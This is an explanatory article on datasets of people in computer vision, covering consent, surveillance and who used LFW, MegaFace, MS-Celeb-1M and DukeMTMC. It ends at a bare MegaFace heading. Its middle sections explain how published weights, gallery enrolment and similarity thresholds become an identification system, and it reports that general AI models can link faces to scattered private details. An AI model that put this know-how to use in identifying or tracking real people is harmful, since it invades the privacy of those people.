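# Computer-vision datasets, surveillance and conference ethics review

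## Datasets of people in computer-vision research

Computer vision is the branch of computer science that extracts information from images and video. Its methods learn mostly from examples, so researchers depend on datasets, which are large collections of pictures, usually with labels. Many of the datasets released for others to download show people, including actors, students, café customers and families who put their holiday photographs online. The makers wanted other researchers to train recognition systems on the pictures and compare results. Police suppliers, military laboratories and surveillance companies have also used some of them. Since about 2019, this use has fed a long argument about consent, how much releasing a dataset contributes to surveillance, and what licences, laws and academic conferences can do about it.

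Six datasets come up throughout the argument:

- Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), from 2007, contains 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 named people. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, in *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, offered it mainly as a test of whether a computer can tell that two photographs show the same person.
- MegaFace, from the University of Washington, consists of photographs that Flickr users had posted under Creative Commons licences. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015) introduced a test collection of one million photographs, and Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman (2017), in *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition*, added a training collection of 4.7 million faces.
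- MS-Celeb-1M is a Microsoft dataset. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *MS-Celeb-1M*, gathered about ten million web images of 100,000 people whom they classed as celebrities.
- DukeMTMC is video of about 2,000 students and passers-by, whom eight cameras filmed on the Duke University campus in 2014. Counts range from 1,812 to 2,700 because, as Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) notes, the original paper and the annotation file disagree.
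- Brainwash takes its name from a San Francisco café with a public webcam. Stewart and Andriluka (2015), in *End-to-end people detection in crowded scenes*, extracted 11,917 stills from webcam footage and marked 91,146 people in them.
- ImageNet is a collection for recognising objects, and people turn up in it anyway. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) reports at least one face in 243,198 of the 1,431,093 images in its best-known subset, or 17%.

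### Labels, training data and benchmarks

A label can be almost anything a computer might have to produce, such as a name, an age or a box around a head. In LFW, each image is labelled with the name of the person at its centre, and the makers took care to label George W. Bush and his father as different people. Brainwash has no names. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, marked the head of every person they could make out.

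Labelling by hand is slow, and the makers of the larger datasets avoided most of it. Guo and colleagues took the people listed in Freebase, a public database of facts, ranked them by how often they appeared on the web, and collected pictures of the top 100,000. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman had pictures without names, so they grouped faces by similarity. Software found 40 million faces in 130,154 Flickr accounts, and a recognition model that others had trained on an earlier dataset, Oxford's VGG-Face, measured how alike the faces within each account were. The researchers counted each group of three or more sufficiently similar faces as an "identity", after a further pass to remove bad groups.

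That procedure gave 672,057 identities, which are not quite the same as people because the procedure assumes that nobody appears in two accounts. The lack of names does not make the faces anonymous, because each record links to the original photograph on Flickr, as Harvey's *MegaFace Dataset* (2021) shows with a sample entry.

Researchers use labelled images to train systems and to compare them. A system learns from training data as the computer adjusts the system's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers agree with the labels. A benchmark combines a fixed dataset with a scoring rule so that researchers can compare systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines the test data as separate from the training data. This separation matters because a system trained on the test pictures can score well by memorising them. Huang and colleagues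 separated the data more strictly in LFW, where no person in a training portion appears in the matching test portion.

For MS-Celeb-1M, Guo and colleagues prepared ten million training images and test photographs of 1,500 celebrities. They published the test photographs of 500 celebrities and held back the rest for competitions. A system's score is the share of test images for which it can name the person while getting 95% of its answers right. Their first system scored 44.2% on the harder of two test sets, which used the photographs least like anything in the training data.

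When a company is said to have "used" a dataset, it matters whether it trained its system on the faces or only tested it on them. If it trained on them, what the system learned from the faces is part of the product. A company that only tested on them learned how well its product works, and those results can also be valuable because they help it persuade customers.

### Why researchers release their data

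Dataset makers most often say they build datasets to compare algorithms. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman counted 938 face-recognition algorithms published in 2016 alone and asked how someone building or buying one could know which was better. Existing contests did not answer this because entrants could train on their own private pictures, so a high score might reflect a better algorithm or just more data. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman therefore had everyone train on the same 4.7 million faces. DukeMTMC's creators had a similar aim for camera tracking. In their paper, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019), they called for shared performance measures and "realistically large benchmark data sets".

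To reproduce a result, another laboratory needs the same images, divided in the same way into training and test sets. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) therefore calls for documented versions and for a dataset that nobody extends or cleans up unless the rules allow it. This conflicts somewhat with the interests of the people in the pictures, because a benchmark is most useful when it never changes, and removing someone's face changes it.

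Guo and colleagues listed a private Google collection of eight million people, while the largest public training set before theirs had about 10,000. They argued that this gap greatly limited what academic groups could contribute. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) credits the public releases with letting researchers train at scale. Intel, Samsung and Google were among the funders of MegaFace, a public dataset, according to the University of Washington's *How well do facial recognition algorithms cope with a million strangers* (2016).

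Dataset creators also gain citations, which matter in academic careers. Raji and Fried (2021), in *About Face*, found that other papers had cited the face datasets in their survey at least 74,211 times. LFW accounted for 3,746 of those citations, and in 2019 its creators received an award for service to the field. However, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) report in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that dataset creators told them colleagues undervalue dataset work.

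### Verification, identification and re-identification

Face detection only finds the faces in a picture. Recognition starts when a system compares them, and it takes several forms.

Face verification checks whether two images show the same person, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's before unlocking. Face identification searches a gallery of known people for the person in an image, as when a photo app suggests which of your friends is in a new picture. Person re-identification matches the same person across cameras, usually by body and clothing, and does not require a name. Staff in a shopping centre could use it to follow a lost child in a yellow raincoat from one camera to the next. Systems for all these tasks typically turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images of the same person, and compare the lists.

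Success at verification does not carry over to identification. Suppose that a system mistakes one stranger for another once in 100,000 comparisons. The owner of a phone will hardly ever notice. A search through a gallery of a million strangers involves a million comparisons and throws up about ten false matches. This is why the first MegaFace benchmark padded its gallery with up to a million "distractors", faces of people for whom nobody was searching. *Labeled Faces in the Wild Home*, the LFW website, now warns that results on verification are a poor guide to performance in one-to-many search. (The older literature can trip a reader up here. Huang and colleagues called the two-photograph task "pair matching" and used "face verification" for the search of a gallery.)

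### Surveillance and biometric data

Surveillance, narrowly defined, is the watching of particular people or places by the police, the military or security staff. A broader definition covers any systematic gathering of information about people, including their movements and habits, by anyone and for any purpose. Software that counts the heads in a café queue is surveillance under the broad definition but probably not under the narrow one, so any tally of surveillance research or patents depends on the definition used.

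Some cases are surveillance under either definition. *DukeMTMC4ReID* (2017), which presents a re-identification dataset made from the Duke footage, opens by calling re-identification "a critical component of modern surveillance systems".

Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour that can identify that person, such as a fingerprint or the embedding of a face. It is less clear whether a plain photograph counts as biometric data. Raji and Fried treat face data as biometric information, as identifying as a fingerprint. Faye Jones, a law professor at the University of Illinois, says in Biometric Update's *MegaFace facial recognition dataset origin raises privacy and liability concerns* that the Illinois biometric privacy law does not cover photographs but should cover scans of the faces in them. On her reading, running recognition software on a folder of holiday pictures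 would change its legal status.

### From volunteers to the web and public cameras

Raji and Fried surveyed 133 face datasets from 1976 to 2019, with about 145 million images of 17.7 million people. A single test set from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) accounts for 14.4 million of the people, so the other 132 datasets share about 3.3 million. Adding up datasets can count the same person several times, such as a much-photographed actor. The totals also exclude video and full-body datasets, and therefore most of the material for re-identification, because the survey doesn't cover them.

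Even so, the growth in dataset size is clear. The table shows Raji and Fried's averages for the 120 datasets they assign to a period.

| Period | Datasets | Average images per dataset | Average people per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 5 | 2,032 | 136 |
| 1996–2007 | 37 | 11,250 | 1,641 |
| 2007–2014 | 33 | 46,308 | 4,078 |
| After 2014 | 45 | 2,620,489 | 75,726 |

(The last average for people must leave out the NIST set, which would by itself push the figure above 300,000.)

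Early datasets were small because researchers had to recruit volunteers, arrange the lighting, take the pictures and label them by hand. The largest such effort was FERET, on which the US Department of Defense and NIST spent $6.5 million. Over 15 photography sessions between 1993 and 1996, it grew to 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Papers from those years often record that the participants had agreed to take part. Some laboratories sent out their data on hard drives, which limited the number of copies.

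Early government collections also drew on police mugshots and visa photographs, whose subjects had not volunteered for research. One NIST test used pictures from the US archive of Mexican visa applicants. Raji and Fried trace the link with policing to 1964, when Woodrow Bledsoe, funded by an undisclosed intelligence agency, tried to use a computer to match a suspect's photograph to a book of mugshots. The usual account, in which researchers stopped seeking consent and began scraping images, fits academic datasets better than government ones.

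LFW marks academic researchers' turn to the web for pictures of faces. Huang and colleagues had a scientific case for using news pictures. Studio photographs vary only in the ways the photographer thinks of, and nobody knows what share of the subjects should have beards or sunglasses. News pictures vary naturally and cost far less. But this way of collecting pictures involved no contact with the people shown. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), which proposes a standard form for documenting datasets and fills one in for LFW, records that nobody explicitly told these people that their pictures were going into a dataset.

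Datasets grew much larger after 2014, when Facebook researchers presented DeepFace, a neural network trained on about four million profile pictures. It scored 97.35% on LFW, close to human performance. Other groups concluded that they also needed millions of images, and the web was the only affordable source. *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* lists the notable training sets of the period and finds that none of their makers had sought informed consent.

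Public cameras were another source of images. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) distinguishes between capturing images of people directly and taking them secondhand. By that distinction, Duke's cameras belong in the first group, with the old photo studios, but a studio volunteer knows what the camera is for. Raji and Fried describe filming with public cameras as "a more subversive photo shoot".

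Datasets kept growing after the survey ended. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists one from 2021 with 260 million images of four million people. It also reports that the original makers no longer distributed ten of the sixteen real-face training sets in its table, and that companies had never released another three. Some newer collections, such as *SynthFaces* (2026), contain computer-generated faces instead.

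### The life of a dataset

Peng and colleagues traced the use of LFW, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC through nearly 1,000 papers and presented their findings as the life cycle of a dataset. DukeMTMC was withdrawn five years after it was collected.

The researchers filmed the campus in 2014 and released the dataset in 2016 with a paper describing it. Other groups then turned the footage into derivatives, which are datasets or pre-trained models made from an earlier dataset. A pre-trained model is a published model with weights already fitted to the data, so its users don't need the images. Downstream use is anything that people other than the creators do with a dataset or with what others have built from it. The recorded downstream users of this dataset include surveillance companies and military universities. The creators withdrew the dataset from distribution in the spring of 2019, but copies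 and derivatives stayed in circulation.

Researchers usually announce a dataset in a paper, and hundreds more papers may report experiments on it, some after its withdrawal. Academic conferences can influence this work through ordinary peer review and through ethics review, a separate assessment of submissions flagged for ethical concerns. But a conference normally first learns of a dataset when a paper about it is submitted, and by then somebody has already filmed the students or downloaded the photographs.

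## How released images become an identification system

Turning a folder of labelled photographs into a system that can name a person on camera takes several steps, and different people usually carry them out. A research group trains a neural network on the photographs and publishes the trained network. A company or police force then adds a gallery of the people it wants to find and chooses how close a match has to be.

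The pictures in MS-Celeb-1M help a network learn to tell faces apart in general, and the network's users can then apply it to people who were never in the dataset. The faces on a watch list need not overlap with those in the training data, and an actor isn't put on a watch list by having pictures in MS-Celeb-1M.

### Training a network to compare faces

In *ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018) described a widely used way to train such a network. They started from a cleaned copy of MS-Celeb-1M with 5.8 million pictures of about 85,000 people. Software located five points on each face, used them to straighten it, and cropped the picture to 112 by 112 pixels. The network then turned each crop into an embedding of 512 numbers.

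At the start of training, these numbers are close to meaningless. The researchers make them useful by training the network to identify which of the 85,000 people is in each picture, a task no customer will need. Each person gets a "centre", also a list of 512 numbers, and the computer adjusts the centres and the network together. All embeddings and centres have the same length, so they differ only in direction. The smaller the angle between an embedding and a centre, the better the picture matches that person.

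An ordinary version of this exercise rewards the network for putting each picture somewhat nearer to the right centre than to any other. That is good enough for the 85,000, but it leaves different people close together, and new faces can easily land in the wrong place. ArcFace therefore adds a handicap, called a margin. Training tries to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

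$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp(s\cos(\theta_{y_i}+m))}{\exp(s\cos(\theta_{y_i}+m))+\sum_{j\neq y_i}\exp(s\cos\theta_j)}$$

- $N$ is the number of pictures that the computer handles in one go (512 in this case), and $i$ counts through them.
- $y_i$ is the person who is really in picture $i$, and $j$ runs over everyone else in the training set.
- $\theta_{y_i}$ is the angle between the picture's embedding and the right person's centre, and $\theta_j$ is its angle to the centre of person $j$.
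- $m$ is the margin, 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees.
- $s$ is a scaling factor, 64, which makes the loss react sharply to small differences in angle.
- $\exp(x)$ is the constant 2.718… raised to the power $x$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The fraction $p_i$ is the probability that the network assigns to the right person after the margin is applied. Suppose a picture lies 60 degrees from its own centre and 70 degrees from the nearest wrong one. Without the margin, the network identifies the picture correctly and the loss is almost zero, so training would barely adjust the network. With the margin, the 60 degrees count as almost 89, the wrong centre appears closer, and the loss rises to about 20. Training then adjusts the network until the picture is closer to its own centre than to any other by more than the margin. Deng and colleagues report that the angle to the right centre starts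 at around 90 degrees and ends at around 30.

They then discard the centres and keep only the part of the network that produces embeddings. This part fits in a file of about 250 megabytes, which contains neither photographs nor a list of the 85,000 people.

### From published weights to a match

Deng and colleagues published their weights, along with the code and the cleaned training data. Whoever downloads the weights can skip the training. Peng and colleagues found 21 public code repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and a user can run such a model as it is or train it further on other pictures. (Whether the dataset's licence covers the weights is a separate question.)

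The next step is to enrol a gallery. The operator runs a picture of each wanted person through the network and stores the embedding with whatever else is known about that person. At the 15 milliseconds per face that Deng and colleagues measured, one processor could enrol ten million people in under two days. An entry doesn't need a name. The example gallery in *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a set of slides by a NIST scientist, includes someone known only as a person seen in London on a certain date.

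To search, the system computes an embedding $a$ from the new picture and compares it with each stored embedding $b$, usually by cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}=\cos\theta$$

Here $a\cdot b$ means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, $\lVert a\rVert$ and $\lVert b\rVert$ are the lengths of the two embeddings, and $\theta$ is the angle between them. A similarity of 1 means the embeddings point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The system reports a match if the similarity reaches a threshold.

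As Grother puts it, the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy. It doesn't come with the dataset or the weights. An investigator may set no threshold and look through the eight or twenty most similar faces. An unattended gate needs a high threshold because nobody is there to catch a mistake.

In *A Comparative Analysis of the Face Recognition Methods in Video Surveillance Scenarios*, Eker and Bal (2022) built a prototype identification system at Havelsan, a Turkish defence and software company. They downloaded nine models that others had trained on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, enrolled 2,627 people, and ran surveillance video through the models with a similarity threshold of 0.25. The video showed 161 of the enrolled people and 110 people who weren't enrolled. The ArcFace model, which scores 99.57% on LFW, correctly left the people who weren't enrolled unmatched only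 70% of the time, averaged over ordinary video and copies with artificial masks and glasses. Across the nine models, this rate ranged from 38% to 88%. A company can therefore use released data to build a working prototype without training a model itself, though this prototype was too inaccurate to rely on.

### Why searching is harder than verifying

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a system wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons, and that a police force searches a gallery of 10 million people for a face from a shop camera. The expected number of false matches is

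$$10{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=10.$$

The officer gets about ten wrong candidates whether or not the person is in the gallery, plus the right one if the person is there and the system finds them. Apple claims the same rate, one in a million, for unlocking a phone with Face ID, which takes a single comparison.

A search therefore needs a far stricter threshold. NIST's search test compares products at a setting that allows false matches in three out of a thousand searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. For one of the test's galleries, which holds 16 million faces, that would mean a false match rate of roughly one in five billion per comparison if comparisons were independent. But a higher threshold also rejects more pictures of the right person. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right face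 often ranked first but scored too low for the software to distinguish it from a false match, so a human had to decide.

The simple multiplication also uses the same false match rate for every pair of different people, although some pairs are more likely to match than others. Algorithms routinely match identical twins to each other. Very small images can produce high scores between people who look nothing alike. For one algorithm that Grother shows, with the same threshold for everybody, the false match rate between men aged 20 to 35 was about one in 24,000 when both were born in Poland and one in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. A gallery in which most people resemble the person in the picture will give many more false matches than the average rate predicts.

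A second difficulty is that the person being searched for may not be in the gallery. Researchers call a test "closed-set" if everyone searched for is in the gallery and "open-set" if some people are not. A closed-set test only requires the system to rank the right face as the most similar, while an open-set test also requires it to reject the most similar face when that face belongs to someone else. Live surveillance is open-set because most people who walk past a camera are not on a watch list.

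Part of the gap in published results comes from mislabeled data, though. On MegaFace, Deng and colleagues' model put the right person first in 81.0% of searches among a million distractors and scored 97.0% at verification. They then checked MegaFace by hand and corrected many wrong labels, which raised the two figures to 98.4% and 98.5%. With the corrected labels, a million extra faces barely reduced this model's accuracy in a closed-set test.

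The best systems now do well on much larger galleries. Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people, and leading algorithms ranked it first when he searched with later photographs, including a full profile from 2014. He thinks a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed if the person is in the gallery, the enrolled picture isn't too old and the new image is good enough, which a blurred face from a ceiling camera often isn't.

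### Training material, yardstick and task

A dataset supplies the training material for a face-recognition network, and changing the dataset alone can greatly increase the share of people the network identifies. Deng and colleagues trained the same kind of network with the same loss on two datasets, then searched 1.58 million Flickr images for people from LFW. The network identified 27% of them after training on CASIA, a set of half a million pictures of 10,000 people, and 81% after training on the cleaned MS-Celeb-1M, with the same rate of false alarms.

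LFW was too small to train a modern network, but it mattered as a benchmark. Peng and colleagues report that the best accuracy on the version of the test that allowed outside training data rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9% by the time of their 2021 study. As scores rose, companies took an interest, and a good score on the same photographs as in 2007 went from being a research result to a selling point. Three of the 38 results added to the LFW website before 2014 were commercial, compared with 41 of the 49 added after 2016.

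By 2017, the Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) test was no longer very informative. It consists of 6,000 pairs of pictures, half showing the same person and half showing two different people. *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (Cheng, Zhu and Gong, 2018) lists the Chinese company Tencent at 99.80% in 2017 and a competitor, Easen Electron, at 99.83%, a difference of about two pairs. With only 3,000 pairs of different people, the test is also too small to measure the rare errors that matter in a search. A system with a false match rate of one in 10,000 would probably complete LFW without a false match, but would produce about 1,000 when searching for one face in a gallery of ten million.

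In 2019 LFW's creators added a disclaimer against using its results to conclude that a product is fit for commercial use. They had once presented the collection as varied compared with studio photographs, but now warned that it lacked variety in the people shown, their poses and the lighting. Raji and Fried cite a 2019 report that 81% of the people the London police's system flagged as suspects on the street were the wrong people. That figure and a 99% score on LFW measure different things, since the first counts errors among alerts and the second counts them among all pairs. A system can be right about nearly every passer-by and still be wrong in most of its alerts if very few passers-by are on the watchlist.

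Vendors now prefer to cite NIST's test results. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier of face recognition, advertises first place in NIST's mugshot searches, the largest of which covers 12 million people. NIST doesn't release its test images, so companies submit their software for testing. Face recognition can therefore be benchmarked without a public dataset, although outside researchers still need images they can download for training.

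Third, a dataset defines the task. Whoever chooses the pictures and the scoring rule chooses the problem that hundreds of other groups will try to solve. Raji and Fried argue that this choice follows the interests of the dataset's makers and funders, and they cite the NIST test with visa photographs, which the Department of Homeland Security funded.

Later users can also change what a dataset is used for. DukeMTMC's creators meant it for tracking several people at once across cameras. Others cropped single people from the footage to make DukeMTMC-ReID, apparently by an entirely automatic process, and Peng and colleagues found that researchers used this re-identification set much more than the original. During the COVID-19 pandemic, another group added masks to the LFW faces, which saved researchers from building their own test for recognising people with covered faces. It is hard to say how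 much such a dataset changes what people work on, because airports and phone makers would have wanted masked recognition in 2020 anyway.

### Bodies, and the faces inside them

A typical re-identification dataset consists of full-body images cropped from fixed-camera footage. Each person has an arbitrary number instead of a name, and the images of one person come from two or more cameras. Training can work much as it does for faces, because a loss like ArcFace's requires only labels indicating which images show the same person.

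The resulting embeddings reflect clothes, build and bags more than faces, so they are useful for following someone through a station in an afternoon but much less useful a week later, when the person is wearing something else. The gallery is also different. It is usually footage from the other cameras, and a search returns a list of places and times. If one of those cameras is above a ticket barrier where the person used a registered card, the card record may link a name to the whole route.

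A dataset of bodies can be turned into a dataset of faces. Cheng and colleagues wanted faces as surveillance cameras capture them, small and blurred, but found that collecting and labelling new footage would cost too much. Instead, they ran a face detector over 881,065 images of bodies from 17 existing re-identification datasets, including Market-1501 and a version of the Duke footage. It found 463,507 usable faces of 15,573 people, about three-quarters of the people in the source data. The researchers removed false detections by hand. They didn't have to work out which faces belonged to the same person, because they could reuse the person numbers from the original datasets. They assumed that nobody appeared in more than one dataset.

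The result was QMUL-SurvFace, then the largest public set of real surveillance faces. About 17,600 of the faces came from Duke. Images of people on that campus had already been used in a tracking dataset and then in a re-identification dataset. Using them for face recognition required no new camera and no contact with the people shown.

The dataset provided only a modest capability to identify people. The average face was 24 pixels high and 20 wide. CentreFace, the best of the five models that Cheng and colleagues tested, ranked the right person first in 29.9% of closed-set searches, compared with 65.2% on MegaFace. In the open-set test, with false alarms for 10% of the people not in the gallery, it returned the right person among its top 20 candidates only 13.8% of the time. Software for sharpening the images didn't help much. These 2018 results show how poorly models trained on web photographs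 performed on images from ceiling cameras, and they gave other researchers a score to improve on.

### What general-purpose images contribute

Many vision systems are first trained on images that have nothing to do with recognising people. In this stage, called pre-training, a network learns a broad task, such as telling apart the objects in ImageNet. Its early layers come to respond to edges, textures and shapes, which are useful for almost any picture. Developers then continue training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Peng and colleagues note that ImageNet is now commonly used for pre-training, and that popular programming tools such as PyTorch and Keras include weights already trained on it. Photographs of dogs and teapots can therefore contribute to the accuracy of a re-identification system. It is hard to say how much they contribute, and it would be odd to call ImageNet a surveillance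 dataset for that reason.

Companies train vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in text, largely on web-scale collections of images with captions. These collections include enormous numbers of people, often with their names next to them. If the models could recognise faces without special training, a purpose-built face dataset would matter less.

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested whether openly available models could tell if two faces belonged to the same person. Many did no better than chance. The table compares the best performer overall, Qwen2-VL-7B, with a dedicated network trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

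| Test (guessing scores 50%) | Qwen2-VL-7B | Trained on MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| LFW people in different poses | 75.3% | 92.1% |
| LFW people at different ages | 72.0% | 95.5% |
| AgeDB, 30-year age gap | 66.0% | 98.3% |

The general model did fairly well on LFW but very poorly when the two pictures were taken decades apart. FaceLLM, a model with extra training on faces, did slightly better on LFW than a general model of the same family and size, which suggests that specialised data still help.

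Newer models have narrowed the gap. *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 200,000 image pairs from LFW, asking for a similarity score from 0 to 1. The best, Gemma4-31B, had false-match and miss rates of 1.3% each when the threshold was set to make them equal. The three dedicated models did worse, at about 5.6%, but that comparison is suspect because networks of this type normally make far fewer mistakes on LFW, as the 99.8% in the table illustrates. The three also missed about 6% of same-person pairs at both strict and very strict thresholds, possibly because some images were prepared incorrectly.

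The order reversed when the researchers set a strict threshold that allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons. Gemma missed 21.4% of the true pairs, and the dedicated models missed about 6%. One reason may be that the general models mostly gave scores in steps of 0.05, which makes it hard to separate a near-certain match from a likely one. Even one in 10,000 is far too loose for a large gallery, because a search of ten million people would produce a thousand false matches.

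LFW can also overstate the accuracy of general models. It consists of news photographs of well-known people, and a model trained on the web may have had the same pictures and captions in its training data. Deng and colleagues removed from their training data everyone who also appeared in the test set. When a model's training data are secret, nobody outside the company that trained it can do that.

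*MMReID-Bench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested re-identification by showing 15 general models a picture of a person and four candidates, one of whom was the same person. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose correctly 92.3% of the time on images from DukeMTMC-ReID, 78.6% on a dataset in which people had changed clothes, and 59.7% when matching a thermal image to an ordinary one. Several other models stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. Four is a very small number of candidates, and adding even a few more made some models less accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost about 30% of its accuracy when the number of candidates rose from five to nine, although GPT-4o's accuracy held up well.

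The models in the 2025 tests are all old by now, so the results probably understate what current models can do. Speed is a more lasting obstacle. A dedicated system computes each embedding once and then compares lists of numbers, which takes very little compute. A general model that looks at two pictures at a time would need ten million separate runs to search a gallery of ten million. General models are better suited to rechecking a shortlist, or to searching footage from a witness's description, which Li and colleagues tried with some success on a small collection of video clips.

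General models can also connect a face to other information they are given. For *MultiPriv*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) created fictional people with faces, names and private details, scattered the details across images and text, and tested whether more than 50 models could put them back together. They report that 60% of the widely used models could, with accuracy of up to 80%. With real people, someone would still have to supply the pictures and documents, but the model could then do the linking that a conventional face-recognition system, which only matches faces, leaves to an investigator.

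## Who used the released datasets

Most of the public evidence about who used these datasets comes from Adam Harvey, an American artist in Berlin, and Jules LaPlace, a technologist. Their project MegaPixels, which Harvey relaunched in 2021 as Exposing.ai, traces datasets of people through the research papers that used them. In 2019 the Financial Times and the New York Times built on this work with interviews and, for MegaFace, a university's download records.

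The evidence of use varies a lot in strength. A police officer who asks for a dataset may never open it, while a company that trains its product on the same images has used them in something it sells. The list below ranks the evidence by how close it comes to the surveillance of a real person.

1. Download request: someone at the organisation asked for the data.
2. Use in a paper: its researchers trained or tested a system on the data and published the results.
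3. Use by a supplier's research team: those researchers work for a company that sells recognition or surveillance systems.
4. Use in a product: the company trained a system that it sells on the data.
5. Use against an identified person: a customer used that product to find, follow or name someone in particular.

Companies publish research but rarely say what data they trained their products on, so it is hard to trace a dataset from a research team to a product. Police forces and intelligence agencies rarely publish computer-vision papers. They mostly appear as names on download requests or as funders, regardless of how they used the data.

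### Finding users through their papers

*Origins and Endpoints* (Harvey, 2021) describes a way to find out who used a dataset. The method is to gather the later papers that cite the one introducing the dataset, which can run to thousands, and read each to judge whether its authors would have needed to download the images. A paper counts if they trained, fine-tuned or tested a system on the images, but not if they only mentioned the dataset or used a model that others had pre-trained on it. Harvey then maps the authors' institutions, as listed on the front page of each paper that counts.

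*Who's using your face?* (2019), a Financial Times investigation that the Irish Times reprinted, reported that Harvey's collection contained more than 300 face datasets and about 5,000 papers citing them.

Reading the papers by hand gives much better evidence than a raw citation count. It still misses anyone who used a dataset but published nothing, and anyone who worked only with pre-trained models, such as the builders of the prototype at Havelsan, the Turkish defence company. The map also relies on the affiliations that authors report, and Harvey calls the locations a proxy.

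Harvey could also trace some individual pictures, because several datasets keep each photograph's Flickr identifier. Harvey's *Transnational Flows of Face Recognition Image Training Data* (2021) covers 30 datasets with 24 million images collected without explicit consent. These included 8,428 photographs from the Flickr accounts of embassies and consulates, mostly American, and 5,667 of those photographs were in MegaFace. Research projects in at least 42 countries used datasets containing the embassy pictures, and the most citations came from China.

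### DukeMTMC

Duke's eight cameras each recorded 85 minutes of video on one day in March 2014. The researchers chose the time between lectures, when the paths were busiest, and the footage includes people walking into the university chapel. Carlo Tomasi, the professor who supervised the work, wrote in a letter (*Video analysis research at Duke*, 2019) to the student newspaper that posters at every entrance to the area explained the research and gave a contact for anyone who wanted footage erased, and that nobody got in touch. The newspaper noted in *You asked about the Duke data set study* (2019) that Tomasi did not mention consent forms.

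According to the Duke Chronicle, Duke's institutional review board (IRB), which reviews research on human subjects, had approved filming in a "defined indoor space" and a dataset that other researchers would have to request. The team instead filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Tomasi admitted both departures, apologised to the people in the footage, and said the board was not to blame because he had failed to consult it.

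The second departure let people get the footage without asking, so Duke had no list of who had requested it. Michael Schoenfeld, a vice president of the university, told the Chronicle that Duke had "no way of knowing" how those who accessed the data had used it. Published papers are therefore the main source on how DukeMTMC was used. The table shows some of the papers that *Duke MTMC Dataset* lists.

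| Organisations | Subject of the paper | Year |
|---|---|---|
| SenseTime and SenseNets | Re-identification | 2018 |
| Megvii | Tracking people across several cameras | 2018 |
| Hikvision | Re-identification | 2018 |
| CloudWalk, IBM and IARPA | Re-identification | 2018 |
| China's National University of Defense Technology and University College London | Detecting objects in surveillance video | 2018 |
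| Army Engineering University of China's People's Liberation Army | Re-identification | 2019 |
| Microsoft | Analysing video from large camera networks | 2018 |
| US Department of Homeland Security | Re-identification | 2019 |
| Vision Semantics, a British company | Re-identification | 2018 |

(Harvey counts organisations that supported a paper as well as those whose staff wrote it. IARPA, for example, is an agency that funds research for US intelligence.)

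The Chinese companies attracted the most attention. In April 2019, a New York Times article named five firms that supplied Chinese police with face-recognition software for tracking the Uyghur minority. Four of them (Megvii, SenseTime, Hikvision and CloudWalk) had tested re-identification research on DukeMTMC or its derivatives. This is solid evidence that the suppliers' research teams used the data, but it doesn't show that the Duke footage improved any system the police in Xinjiang were running.

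The Chronicle reported 143 verified citations from China, 47.8% of the world total, and 57 from the United States. These figures would be easier to interpret alongside China's share of all re-identification research in those years. If Chinese groups were writing about half of the field's papers, they would account for about half of the citations to any popular dataset. The users are also hard to sort neatly by country, because two of the papers in the table, one by CloudWalk and IBM and one by the Chinese military university and University College London, appear on both Harvey's list of Chinese users and the list of American and European ones.

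The research done at SenseTime and Hikvision was close to what the dataset's creators had hoped for when they released the data. Harvey accepts that Chinese companies had the same technical reasons for using the footage as everyone else. Tomasi wrote that he had never worked on facial recognition and that his group studied the motion of objects in video, "whether they are people, cars, fish or other". But the US Army Research Laboratory had supported both the dataset and a 2017 follow-up paper, whose stated applications included the "automated analysis of crowds and social gatherings for surveillance and security applications". The creators had not planned for who would use the data, or for SeeQuestor, a police supplier, to help pay for turning the footage into QMUL-SurvFace.

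Other campus datasets had more direct ties to security agencies from the start. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, researchers pointed a camera with an 800-millimetre telephoto lens out of an office window and photographed more than 1,700 students and staff on their way to and from class. Harvey lists IARPA, the Office of Naval Research and the US Special Operations Command among the dataset's funders.

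Duke took its website down on 25 April 2019, but Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, has documented that researchers kept using the data.

### MegaFace

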